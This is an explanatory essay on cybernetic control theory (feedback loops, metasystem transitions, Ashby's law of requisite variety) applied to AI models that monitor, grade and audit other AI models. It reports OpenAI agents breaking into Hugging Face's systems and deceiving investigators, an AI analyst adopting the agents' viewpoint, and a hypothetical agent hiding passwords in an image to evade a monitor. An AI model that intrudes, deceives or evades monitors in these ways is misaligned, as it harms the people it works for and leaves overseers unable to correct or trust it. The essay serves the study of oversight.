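# Cybernetic theories of control levels and the prospects of AI systems overseeing AI

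## Control levels and AI systems that oversee other AI systems

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves. The field took its name from a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and its simplest models describe a single regulator. Later writers asked how one regulator comes to control others, and what keeps it in that position. That question is now also a practical one, because companies use AI models to judge, train, monitor and audit other AI models. The model that does this work is the overseer, and the model beneath it is the overseen system.

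The basic unit of cybernetic theory is the feedback loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a goal (say 20 degrees), and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heating changes the temperature, the thermostat measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The thermostat can correct for an open window or a frosty night without identifying the cause, because both lower the temperature it measures.

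The goal of 20 degrees has to be set from outside this loop, and a second loop can do that. *Control hierarchy*, a 2001 entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, describes adding an infrared sensor that detects whether anyone is in the room. The second loop sets the thermostat higher if someone is there and lower if the room is empty. It acts only on the first loop's goal, not directly on the heating, and it has a different kind of goal, which is to keep people comfortable without wasting fuel. A designer can keep adding loops in this way, each setting the goal of the loop below it.

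A control level is a part of a system that sets or corrects the behaviour of the parts below it. The infrared loop is a control level over the thermostat, and the thermostat is one over the heating. Living things also have control levels. In the same entry's example, the goal of survival sets the goal of staying hydrated, which sets the goal of drinking a glass of water, and so on down to keeping the hand steady. Levels can also arise without a designer. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the joining of several systems under a new level that controls them.

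The infrared sensor measures presence, not comfort. The designer assumed that people who are present want the higher temperature, but someone asleep under two blankets may not, and the second loop cannot detect this. The top loop in any such system relies on a similar proxy, because its goal comes from people outside the system. Economists use the term "principal" for the person or body on whose behalf someone else acts, and the term also applies to oversight. In the heated room, the principal is whoever sits there. For an AI model, it may be a user, a company or a public authority, and these do not always want the same thing.

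### Why people hand the work to AI

Until recently the level above an AI model consisted mostly of people, who rated its answers, reviewed its code and read its logs. There is now too much material for people to review it all. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported OpenAI's account of a monitoring system that had covered tens of millions of sessions of the company's own coding agents in five months. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and using software tools.) Even ten million sessions in five months come to about 67,000 a day, and at ten minutes each, reading them would take some 1,400 people working full time. OpenAI could have people read a random sample to estimate how often agents misbehave, but this would not stop a particular agent that was about to delete a database.

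People investigating an incident involving AI agents may have too much material to read without help from AI. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used. They gave most of the reading to AI analysts, using roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, and judged that a similar investigation in the same time would otherwise have been "completely infeasible". Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How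 reliably can AI audit AI?*, took the case as a sign of what to expect in future. It seems inescapable to them that models will have to oversee other models, but they added that nobody yet has a proper science of such oversight.

More readers would not solve every problem. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that some machinery, such as the fuel injection in a car, runs too fast for a person to step in. In its other example, the obstacle is a lack of understanding. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, people can test the result and sometimes prove that it has certain properties, but watching the changes as they happen achieves little, because even the program's developers often do not know what a given change will do.

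Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a rival conclusion in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that the current design of agents hinders human overseers, and that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They propose designing agents and workplaces around human overseers' needs, with as much care as developers give to the agents' abilities. That could well improve the oversight people still do, but it would not obviously help people oversee 67,000 sessions a day. It also leaves open how people are to check an AI overseer once they rely on it.

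### Four jobs for an overseer

An AI overseer may judge answers, for example by picking the better of two replies or marking a solution against a list of criteria, and someone then uses the verdict.

The overseer may also supply the training signal by scoring what another model produces. A training algorithm then adjusts that model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Of the four jobs, this one is closest to the infrared loop because it changes how the lower system tends to behave from then on.

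An AI monitor reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts), or both as the agent works, and raises an alarm or blocks the next step. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes this use of language models as common. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally, and developers often build those monitors from their own internal models. The monitor and the agent may therefore be closely related models, or the same model.

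AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists what a monitor has to catch: mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of an unapproved strategy. A mistake may be obvious from a single command, but a strategy may become visible only across hundreds of commands that look harmless individually.

Lastly, an auditor reviews the records afterwards to establish what a system did, as the analysts did in the Hugging Face case. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses the terms differently, with "audit" for checks on a model before its release and "investigate" for the inquiry after an incident.

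### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, although the two terms mean the same thing in ordinary speech and in much regulation. In their scheme, control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, as when a program cannot exceed a fixed limit. Oversight acts afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people reasons to avoid future failures. A bank exercises oversight when it discovers a fraud in time to reverse the payment.

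The paper counts safety training as control because it shapes a model's outputs before anyone uses it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour before release, counts as oversight even though it also comes early, because finding a flaw does not fix it. This leads to the paper's most useful claim, that oversight can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight concerns human supervisors, but it fits the four jobs of an AI overseer well enough. A model that supplies a training signal exercises control, as does a monitor that can block a command. A monitor whose alerts are reviewed later provides oversight, and so does an auditor. A judge may do either, depending on how its verdicts are used. In terms of the thermostat, oversight does the sensing and comparing and control does the acting, so an auditor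 whose findings never change anything measures the system without regulating it.

Whether a task counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. The inspector oversees the line if he is considered separate from it, but if the two are considered one system, his work is part of how that system controls its output. They accept that this is partly a choice for management, and ask only that managers state it openly, along with the purpose of the arrangement and how it can fail. They also insist that having a human in the loop does not by itself show that a system is meaningfully supervised, and that in some settings no available method is enough. The same caution must apply to an AI model in the loop.

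AI researchers tend to use "oversight" more loosely. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties in an AI system. The paper calls this a weaker notion than scalable oversight, which is the search for methods that let a less capable supervisor, human or AI, reliably supervise a more capable AI. The eventual aim of scalable oversight is to supervise well enough to train systems beyond human ability. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both oversight and control, which is convenient when discussing the two together.

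### Stable supervision, capture and drift

Suppose a company places an overseer above a model and the arrangement works on the first day. The model then gets new training, new tools and harder tasks, and perhaps a stronger model replaces it.

Supervision is stable if the overseer keeps detecting and correcting departures from the principal's aims as both it and the systems it oversees change. For example, a monitor might block a coding agent from copying passwords out of a company's network. Six months later, a more capable agent might hide the passwords in an image file, and the monitor, which the company has since retrained, might block that too. A good score against today's agent is therefore weak evidence of stability, which depends on whether the monitor scores as well against the next agent.

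Capture occurs when the overseer's judgments come to serve the ends or the viewpoint of the overseen system. There was a mild case in the Hugging Face investigation, where the AI analysts were instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that this model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing, and they feared that its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deceptions look better than they were. The investigators give no rate for this, but they noticed it and adjusted their instructions, so a human level above the analysts was still making some corrections. The case shows that capture can occur without a plot. The analyst read millions of words from one point of view and adopted it, although, as far as anyone could tell, the agents had not written their transcripts to win over such a reader.

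Drift occurs when an overseer and the system it oversees move together away from the principal's aims, without either steering that way. Suppose a hospital wants accurate summaries of patient records, and one model writes them while another grades them. The grader gives slightly higher grades to confident prose. The writer is trained on those grades, so its summaries become a little more confident, and the hospital then trains the next grader on the writer's best-scoring work. After several rounds, the summaries have lost most instances of "possibly" and "unconfirmed", which the doctors needed, yet their grades are the highest so far. Drift is hard to detect from inside the loop because the two models agree.

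An overseer can also fail by being too weak and missing problems more or less at random. This is neither capture nor drift, though it may turn into one of them. The misses stop being random if training rewards the overseen system for whatever the overseer fails to catch.

All three are working terms rather than standard ones in cybernetics or AI research, but the older literature has close equivalents. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes*, Glanville (1982) observed that a thermostat controls the heating only from one point of view. The room's temperature makes the thermostat switch, and the heating produces part of that temperature, so the heating partly controls the thermostat. This is true of any working feedback loop, including AI overseers, which take most of their evidence from the system they oversee. It becomes something like capture when the overseen system's influence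 on the overseer dominates. If a builder mounts the thermostat directly above the radiator, the radiator's heat determines nearly the whole reading, and the thermostat shows 20 degrees while the room stays cold.

A second set of equivalents comes from *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995), which discusses cells, insects and human societies. It describes the levels of an organisation as competing, with the systems at each level pulling activity towards what favours their own survival. A part that succeeds in this at the expense of the whole resembles an overseen system that has captured its overseer. The paper also describes how cooperation declines. Variation eventually produces free riders, and selection favours them because they gain more from cooperation than those who contribute to it. As in drift, nobody has to intend the decline, but the likeness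 is looser because free riders profit from it, whereas in the hospital neither model has to gain anything. Heylighen and Campbell did not apply any of this to AI, so the comparison needs its own evidence.

Cybernetic theory makes testable claims. For example, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety says that a controller can cancel only as much variety in disturbances as it has in its own responses. AI researchers have begun to measure what happens when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, or when a model reviews similar models, mostly without reference to the cyberneticists. Which conditions lead to stable supervision, which to capture and which to drift, and are they the same in the theory and the experiments?

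## Theories of how a new level of control arises

An AI overseer can be stable or captured only if it controls something, and it is not always obvious when one part of a system has begun to control the rest. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the Soviet computer scientist Valentin Turchin gave the most ambitious cybernetic answer. He tried to explain all of evolution, from the first living cells to scientific theories and modern industry, as repeated instances of one kind of event, the metasystem transition.

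### What a metasystem transition is

Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin wrote with Cliff Joslyn, gives the clearest definition. In it, a system S of any kind is copied, perhaps with variations, and the copies become parts of a larger system, S′. This larger system has an additional mechanism that controls both the copies' behaviour and their production. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S, and the creation of S′ is a metasystem transition.

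Turchin and Joslyn's classic example is the multicellular organism. A cell can live alone, but in a body it is one of millions, and the body controls what each cell does and which cells multiply. This second kind of control, over production, has a direct counterpart in AI, although Turchin and Joslyn were not writing about AI overseers. A monitor that blocks an agent's commands controls behaviour, while an overseer that supplies a training signal also controls production, because its scores shape every copy of the next version.

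Turchin and Joslyn call S the scope of a metasystem transition and the number of copies of S its scale. The scope may be smaller than it first appears. When a country forms an army, the scope is the individual conscript, not the society. The scale can be as small as one, because a new level of control above a single system counts even if there are no copies of that system. Adding an infrared sensor to set one thermostat's goal is a metasystem transition of scale one, and putting one monitor above one agent may be another.

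The two authors also give a formula. If A is the highest activity in the old system and A′ is the activity of the new level, then:

control of A = A′

The new activity is to control the old one. The formula describes what a level does, so people can apply it without knowing the system's internal structure.

### From movement to culture

Turchin used the formula to describe the evolution of animals and people in six steps. The book's third chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, begins with the parts of a primitive cell. Their positions were random until membranes, cilia and flagella connected them and set them in motion, so the first step is control of position = movement. At first this movement had no relation to the cell's surroundings. Then outside stimuli began to trigger it, which gives the second step, control of movement = irritability, or the simple reflex.

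In the next step, a net of nerve cells comes between the stimulus and the response. The response now depends on a goal as well as the stimulus, and Turchin's formula for this step is *control of irritability = complex reflex*. Turchin (1991) called the simple reflex the stage of the hydra and the complex reflex the stage of the ant, which has elaborate programmes of behaviour that do not depend on its own experience. An animal that can learn also forms new connections during its life, as Pavlov's dogs did when they learned to salivate at a signal for food, and the formula for this further step is *control of reflex = associating*.

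A learning animal can still connect only things that its surroundings present together. Turchin argued in *The Phenomenon of Science* that a dog may know that a bench can be moved, and may jump over a fence if the bench is already beside it, but an untrained dog will not think of dragging the bench there. A person can imagine the combination before seeing it, and Turchin's formula for this is control of associating = thinking. The last step is control of thinking = culture, in which people use language to build models of the world together. Each transition allows something that was fixed at the previous stage to be changed by trial and error.

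Turchin and Joslyn's computing examples are easier to check, because people built every level. The top level of a mechanical calculator carries out the four operations of arithmetic. A stored-program computer adds a level above this, the program, which determines which operations the hardware performs. The programming language Fortran added a third level, a translator that turns what the user writes into a program for the machine.

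They remark that an instrument always has a human user at the top, "so we may not mention it". Leaving out the user is harmless for a Fortran translator, which does only what the user's text specifies. It is less safe for AI overseers, because the formula also applies to the user's position. The people who corrected their AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation did control the level below. A hospital manager who accepts an AI grader's scores without checking them has formal authority over the grader but does not control it.

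### How levels form and grow

A metasystem transition can happen without anyone planning it. In Principia Cybernetica's *Trial-and-error in a Metasystem Transition*, Turchin argued that evolution must proceed in levels because of combinatorics. If five components form a stable chain in only one order, random collisions will produce it fairly soon, because there are 5! = 120 possible orders. Fifty components have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so random collisions will practically never produce the right one.

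A stable group of five components can serve as a single block in something larger. If 25 components must all fall into place at once, the right order is one of about 1.6 × 10²⁵. If each group of five is stable by itself, the five groups take roughly 120 trials each, and arranging the groups takes about 120 more, for a total of about 720.

This is a good argument for levels of structure, as long as the intermediate groups can survive alone. It is a weaker argument for levels of control. Turchin wrote that a control hierarchy grows in parallel, with the laws of physics as the controlling factor, but a larger structure can contain a block without correcting anything the block does.

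In Heylighen and Turchin's account (*The trial-and-error method*, 1996), trials can draw on foreknowledge, and evolution follows as long as something eliminates the bad trials and retains the good ones. So it also covers engineers, who design an overseer deliberately rather than relying on random collisions. A company that tries several monitors and keeps one fits this description, but which one it keeps depends on how it chooses. If it can easily count false alarms but has no good way to count missed offences, it will tend to keep lenient monitors, although nobody decided they should be lenient.

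Turchin thought that control begins to appear while there are still few copies, because trial and error works only on small combinations, and that the copies multiply greatly afterwards. He called this multiplication the branching growth of the penultimate level, meaning the level just below the new top one. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* explains it as positive feedback. Once a mechanism can control the copies, it becomes useful to have more of them and more kinds of them, and the greater their variety, the more useful it is to improve the mechanism. Growth is rapid at first and slows as the system approaches a new equilibrium. Examples include the cells of early organisms, which increased in number until bodies reached their present sizes.

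If AI follows the same pattern, having a working monitor will lead a company to run more agents, which will increase the monitor's workload. OpenAI's session figures are not enough to test this, because the number of sessions would probably have risen anyway as agents became cheaper and more capable.

A new level can begin with very little control. According to Turchin and Joslyn, control in the first multicellular organisms amounted to holding the cells together, which happened through the laws of nature, without any separate controlling part. By that standard, even a shared message board, such as the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, might be the start of a control level.

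In *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, Sharov (1998) describes an alternative to copying the parts, symbiosis, in which different and previously independent components join. AI oversight has arrangements that resemble both, since a monitor may be a copy of the agent it watches or a different model from another company. Sharov adds that either kind of transition succeeds only if cooperation between the components is stable. Heylighen and Campbell observed that a part can gain at the expense of the whole, and wherever this is possible, stable cooperation is uncertain.

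### Stricter ideas of control

*Semantic Control Systems* (Joslyn, 1995) distinguishes a weak sense of "control" from a strong one. In the weak sense, one thing controls another if it limits what the other can do. A valley controls a ball because the ball rolls to the bottom and stays there. In the strong sense, something remains steady despite changes that would otherwise make it vary, as if the ball stayed at one point on the slope while the valley changed shape under it.

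Joslyn warned that if every stable equilibrium counted as control, control systems would be "omnipresent" and the word would no longer distinguish anything. A spinning top holds its position through constant activity, but its position shifts when someone tilts the table, so nothing controls that position in the strong sense. A ball bolted to a pedestal does not qualify either, because it had no freedom of movement for a controller to restrict.

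In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues use a still stricter definition, reserving the term "regulation" for the work of a dedicated subsystem whose activity is "dynamically decoupled" from the processes it regulates. Their main example is a bacterium swimming towards food. Receptors detect a chemical outside the cell, and a protein called CheY carries the signal to the motors that turn the flagella, the cell's whip-like tails. When CheY binds to a motor, the motor reverses and the bacterium tumbles, which changes its direction. The bacterium's metabolism makes the receptors and CheY and supplies the energy, but it does not determine the signal, which depends on the chemical outside and the structure of the proteins, not on how much of each protein the cell has made.

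They contrast this with a common form of feedback in cells. A series of enzymes makes a product, which binds to an early enzyme and slows it down. The more product there is, the slower the cell makes it, so the amount stays fairly steady. Most engineers would call this regulation, but Bich and colleagues do not, because the supposed regulator is just the concentration of the product. They call it "dynamic stability", in which the whole network absorbs a disturbance and no particular part is responsible for the response. By this standard, an early organism whose cells merely hold together has no regulation yet, whereas Turchin and Joslyn count it as the beginning of a control level.

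The strict definition has a practical reason. A response that has to spread through many local interactions becomes slower and less reliable as the system grows, and it may not settle into the right state for a given disturbance. Bich and colleagues think dedicated regulators allowed early cells to overcome this limit. However, they are writing about single-celled organisms, and one of their conditions is that the organism produces its own regulator. Companies install AI overseers from outside, so that condition must be dropped for the account to apply to them.

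Decoupling is more helpful, because it describes what the AI analysts in the Hugging Face case partly lacked when they adopted the agents' perspective. But a regulator can be decoupled from the processes that produce it, as the bacterium shows, so being built from the same model as its agent does not by itself disqualify a monitor. Its suitability depends on whether it responds to what the agent has done or only to the agent's account of it, and only experiments can settle that.

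### When does a new control level exist?

None of these writers offers a test for AI overseers, but their accounts can be combined into a short one. A new control level exists if:

1. The lower system has some activity that could go in more than one way. Joslyn's bolted ball fails this condition.
2. What the upper part does makes a difference to that activity, or to which versions of the lower system get produced. This is Turchin's formula together with his point about production.
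3. The upper part's influence varies with circumstances and tends to bring the activity back when something disturbs it. This is Joslyn's strong sense of control.
4. The lower system does not by itself determine how the upper part responds. This is the decoupling that Bich and colleagues require.

A system that meets only the first two conditions has control in Joslyn's weak sense, which is roughly Turchin's rudimentary stage.

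A model that reads another model's code and writes comments in a file that nobody opens does not create a control level. The comments may be accurate, and the coding model may have no influence over them, but they fail the second condition.

Suppose the coding model receives the comments but can ignore them. Comparing its code with and without the comments would show whether they have any effect. If the code is the same, the commentator still controls nothing. If the coding model fixes spelling mistakes but ignores every security warning, the commentator has a control level over spelling. If an engineer reads the comments and retrains the coding model in response, the commentator and the engineer together form the control level, which disappears if the engineer stops reading.

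A model whose scores determine another model's training comes much closer to qualifying as a new level of control. The lower model's tendencies would stay fixed without further training, but now they vary with the scores, which is the kind of change Turchin looked for. The scores also affect production in his sense. But the power to change training is not enough. A grader that gives every answer the same score fails the third condition, because the training algorithm has no basis for reinforcing some answers over others.

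The fourth condition can also stop holding over time. In the hospital example, the writer's habits gradually become the standard by which each new grader judges the writer. The scores still change the training, but less and less of the information in them comes from outside the pair, so a control level can fade even while all its parts are still operating.

None of the checklist's four conditions concerns the principal. A grader that reliably trains a model to sound confident, and corrects it whenever it hedges, may meet all four and still harm the hospital. Stable supervision requires a control level that pursues the right goal.

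### Does the theory fit everything?

Critics can object that Turchin's description of a metasystem transition fits almost anything. In *From Step to Step*, he counts the stone-tipped spear, farming, the smelting of metal and the use of engines as metasystem transitions. Even a tool together with the objects it works on forms a metasystem. He proposes that one may assume a metasystem transition behind any qualitative change, at some level of the system's structure. If so, it is hard to see what could count against the theory, because if a major change involved no visible transition, a defender could always say that the transition took place at a lower level.

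In a foreword to Turchin's book, the historian Loren Graham wrote that critics would ask whether it gave readers a clear understanding of the term "metasystem transition". Turchin, Heylighen and colleagues (1996) described their own view of control as "very broad".

The theory identifies levels by what they do. Anyone claiming a transition to a new level has to name two activities, A and A′, and show that A′ controls A. This is more demanding than calling something complex or organised, and it suits AI because people can often observe a model's behaviour without understanding its internal workings. It also suggests an experiment in which someone alters the overseer's verdicts and checks whether the overseen system behaves differently.

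I find no such discipline in some of Turchin's own cases.

 

Turchin's article with Joslyn gives the joining of cells into a multicellular organism as the classic example, yet in the third chapter of his book he wrote that this transition is purely structural and cannot be described in functional terms. He accepted that an anthill is a metasystem relative to the individual ant, but called it "a blind alley" because ants do not build new models of the world together. He may be right, but he was judging with hindsight, and the formula gives no way to tell a new stage from a dead end in advance.

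In his dialogue *Epistemology*, Turchin says that a statement has meaning only if it helps people generate predictions, either directly or through other statements. His own theory meets this standard because it predicts, for example, that a new level appears after the parts it controls. In a review of Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science*, Joslyn (1986) doubted that this was true of the last step of the sequence. He argued that culture probably did not arise after human thought, because the two developed together and other primates may have a rudimentary culture of learned behaviour. If Joslyn is right, the theory is at least open to refutation, but one of its main examples is wrong.

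The prediction of branching growth is too loose to test properly, because Turchin did not specify how soon the parts should multiply after control appears, or by how much. Joslyn also complained that the book makes almost no use of information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey. Without something like it, one can use Turchin's formula to find a control level but not to work out whether that level is strong enough for its task. Ashby's law of requisite variety does quantify what a controller needs, and Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy extends it to the number of levels.

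## What a controller needs, and when more levels help

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a game to work out how much a controller can control. Two players, D and R, share a table of letters. D chooses a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wins if the letter is an *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
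|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D stands for disturbance and R for regulator, Ashby's word for a controller that holds something steady. R can always win with this table by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could just as easily force *b* every time, or *c* every time.

Suppose R loses the use of column γ. R can still get an *a* against rows 1 and 2, but row 3 now gives a *c* or a *b*, so at least two different letters will turn up over many rounds. If R has only column α left, D's three moves produce three different letters, and D determines the result. Ashby showed that if no letter repeats within a column, and D has *r* moves and R has *c*, there are at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. He called this the law of requisite variety and summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of distinguishable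 states or moves.

### The law in bits

Variety is usually easier to measure in bits, because division then becomes subtraction. A choice among eight equally likely possibilities is three bits, and a choice among four is two. A regulator with four responses to eight equally likely disturbances therefore leaves at least one bit of variation in the outcome.

If some disturbances are more common than others, entropy replaces the simple count. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty in bits about which state will occur. The law then becomes:

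H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

E is the outcome that has to stay within limits, such as a room's temperature. K is buffering, the variation that the surroundings absorb without any action by the regulator, as thick walls do for a room. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the regulator's response once the disturbance is known.

The proof, leaving out K, takes three steps. First, we can split the joint uncertainty about D and R in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). Second, because no letter repeats within a column, the outcome varies at least as much as the disturbance when R's move is fixed, so H(D|R) cannot exceed H(E|R). Third, H(R) + H(E|R) cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Together, these steps give the law, H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

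The term H(R|D) measures the regulator's ignorance of how to respond to each disturbance. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits the term to the Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin, although it already appears in Ashby's derivation. If a regulator picks its responses at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two cancel, and the regulator provides no control. Giving such a regulator more responses makes each choice less likely to be right.

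The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is the information that the regulator's moves carry about the disturbance. The law can therefore also be stated in a second form, that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Ashby matched this to a theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The limit can lie in what the regulator observes, as in Ashby's example of a driver peering through a rain-covered windscreen. An AI monitor that sees only an agent's final command is limited in a similar way. The limit can also lie in how the regulator can act, as in his example of a ship with a stuck rudder. This resembles the position of an AI monitor that sees everything but can only send an email.

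A channel can also be too slow or open too rarely. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on what evidence the law should require from AI agents, argues that an audit at a single point in time is the wrong class of regulator if it is the only oversight, because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper calls this an application of Ashby's law and not a proof, which is fair, because it doesn't measure either the audit or the agents' behaviour in bits.

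No experiment could overturn the law, which Ashby compared to the statement that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Experiments can still fill in the table by finding which responses deal with which disturbances.

### What an overseer does not have to match

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the often-quoted version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variety as the thing it controls, because it leaves out K. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. The often-quoted version would be bleak for AI oversight, since a capable coding agent can write far more programs than any monitor has responses.

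Ashby's book has a clearer example in a second table, where the disturbance, D, has five moves and the regulator, R, has four. Each letter in the table is an outcome, and the same outcome can now appear more than once in a column. R wins when the outcome is *a*. One of its responses produces *a* against four of D's moves, and another produces *a* against the fifth, so R can win every round with two responses. To reach its goal, a regulator only has to distinguish between disturbances that need different responses.

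The same holds for a monitor that can only allow or block. If the principal wants 1% of an agent's actions blocked, the distinction between harmful and harmless carries about 0.08 bits per action. A yes-or-no verdict can carry up to one bit, which is ample in principle. Ashby set his readers a similar exercise about an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying twenty bits a second. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The dangers amount to at most ten bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so it has enough capacity for them even though the insect misses most of what happens in the meadow.

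Counting the verdicts an overseer can give doesn't measure how hard it is to reach the right one. A chess arbiter who knows the rules can stop a grandmaster's illegal moves, however strong the grandmaster is. Judging whether a move is *good* also requires only a one-bit answer, but a judge who is not a strong player and has no chess program to consult will often get it wrong. A large capability gap between overseer and overseen system therefore matters much more for some tasks than for others. Ashby's law gives a lower bound on what remains uncontrolled, and an overseer with plenty of variety but a bad rule for using it will do worse than that bound.

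The number of distinctions a monitor needs to make can also grow. When the agent hides passwords in an image file, a monitor that searches text for passwords cannot tell that image from an ordinary one, although the difference now matters to the company. A monitor that once had requisite variety may therefore lack it later, even if no one has changed it.

If a regulator is too small, Ashby suggested accepting a lower standard, enlarging the regulator or, failing that, looking for a constraint, meaning a regularity that makes the real variety of disturbances smaller than it seemed. He was thinking mainly of constraints that people discover in nature, but engineers can also impose them. A company that limits its agent to ten commands instead of ten thousand makes the monitor's job easier without changing the monitor.

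Timing also matters. A thermostat on a water bath cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, and reacts only once the water has begun to cool. Ashby called this regulation by error. The better such a regulator works, the less information it gets, because its only source is variation in the outcome it is trying to keep steady. A company that improves its monitor only by studying incidents would face the same problem, since months without incidents teach it little about the next agent.

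*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contrasts regulation by error, which responds after the regulated variable has changed, with regulation by cause, which responds to the disturbance itself. For example, a cow in a stream of icy air starts producing heat as soon as its skin senses the cold, before its blood temperature falls. Regulation by cause can in principle be perfect, whereas regulation by error always leaves some variation. A monitor that reads a command before it runs can likewise act before any damage occurs, unlike an auditor who starts from the damage.

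The law also takes the goal as given. Ashby added another player, C, who tells R which letter to aim for. If R is a perfect regulator, C gets any letter it asks for, whatever D does. C is in the principal's position, and its control is only as good as R's. But the mathematics includes no check that R is still aiming for the letter C wants.

### Must a controller model what it controls?

Conant and Ashby went further than requisite variety. People who design regulators often build a model of the system first, and Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a model is necessary. Their paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", became one of the best-known sentences in cybernetics, but it claims much more than they proved.

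In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system produces events S with fixed probabilities, the regulator produces events R, and each pair of events determines an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy H(Z) as small as possible. All of an optimal regulator's responses to any one system event must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and so lower the entropy further. One can therefore keep a single response for each event and discard the rest, which leaves a rule that assigns one response to every system event. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

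They acknowledged that an optimal regulator need not be a model in this sense, since it may choose at random between responses that work equally well. Such a regulator is more complicated than it has to be, however. They also conceded that "model" has so many definitions that one could make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definition.

Critics think the good regulator theorem proves less than its title suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth called it perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. On his reading, the proof shows that the best noise-free regulator behaves *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response, but the regulator need not do this internally. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reduces the theorem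 to the claim that, under strong assumptions, an entropy-minimising agent has a deterministic policy, meaning it always does the same thing in the same situation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the definitions of "model" and "good" are too loose.

An AI monitor that blocks every action shows the problem with Conant and Ashby's standard for a "good" regulator. Nothing ever happens, so the outcome is constant and its entropy is zero. By that standard the monitor is an optimal regulator, and a very simple one. Its "model" of the agent is the same response to everything the agent does.

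Researchers have since proved better-founded versions. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) shows that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. The model therefore depends partly on the observer's interpretation. The paper accepts that the model can be trivial, which accounts for cases like the monitor that blocks everything. *General agents contain world models* reaches a stronger conclusion: an agent able to pursue goals flexibly must have learned a model that predicts its environment. It also gives a procedure for extracting the model. That result concerns flexible agents, so a monitor with one narrow task could fall outside it.

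None of these theorems requires an overseer to contain a working copy of the system it oversees. If they did, a weaker model could not oversee a stronger one. Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper does support a more modest claim, that if the system's statistics change over time, the best rule for responding to it changes too. A monitor fitted to one agent's behavior therefore regulates well only until that behavior changes.

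### Adding levels

If a single regulator is too weak, one can put another above it. *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993) gives Aulin's version of this idea, which is that the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the less certain their responses, the more levels of control an organisation needs for the same result. Aulin adds that greater hierarchy can compensate for a lack of ability only "to a certain extent".

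The law began as a claim about societies. According to van der Zouwen (1983), in *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy*, Aulin held that the more a society produces per head, the less hierarchy it needs, and that democracy therefore flourishes as the economy grows. A reader can doubt this historical claim and still accept the point about regulators.

Ashby's work on selection in stages suggests how much an extra level can add. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. If one person selects with two bits and another with three, they cannot be sure of arriving at a single card, because together they supply at most five bits. By the same reasoning, if disturbances carry six bits and each regulator can remove two, at least three levels are needed. Three are enough only if each level makes distinctions that the others have not, since two people who both ask whether the card is red gain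 only one bit between them.

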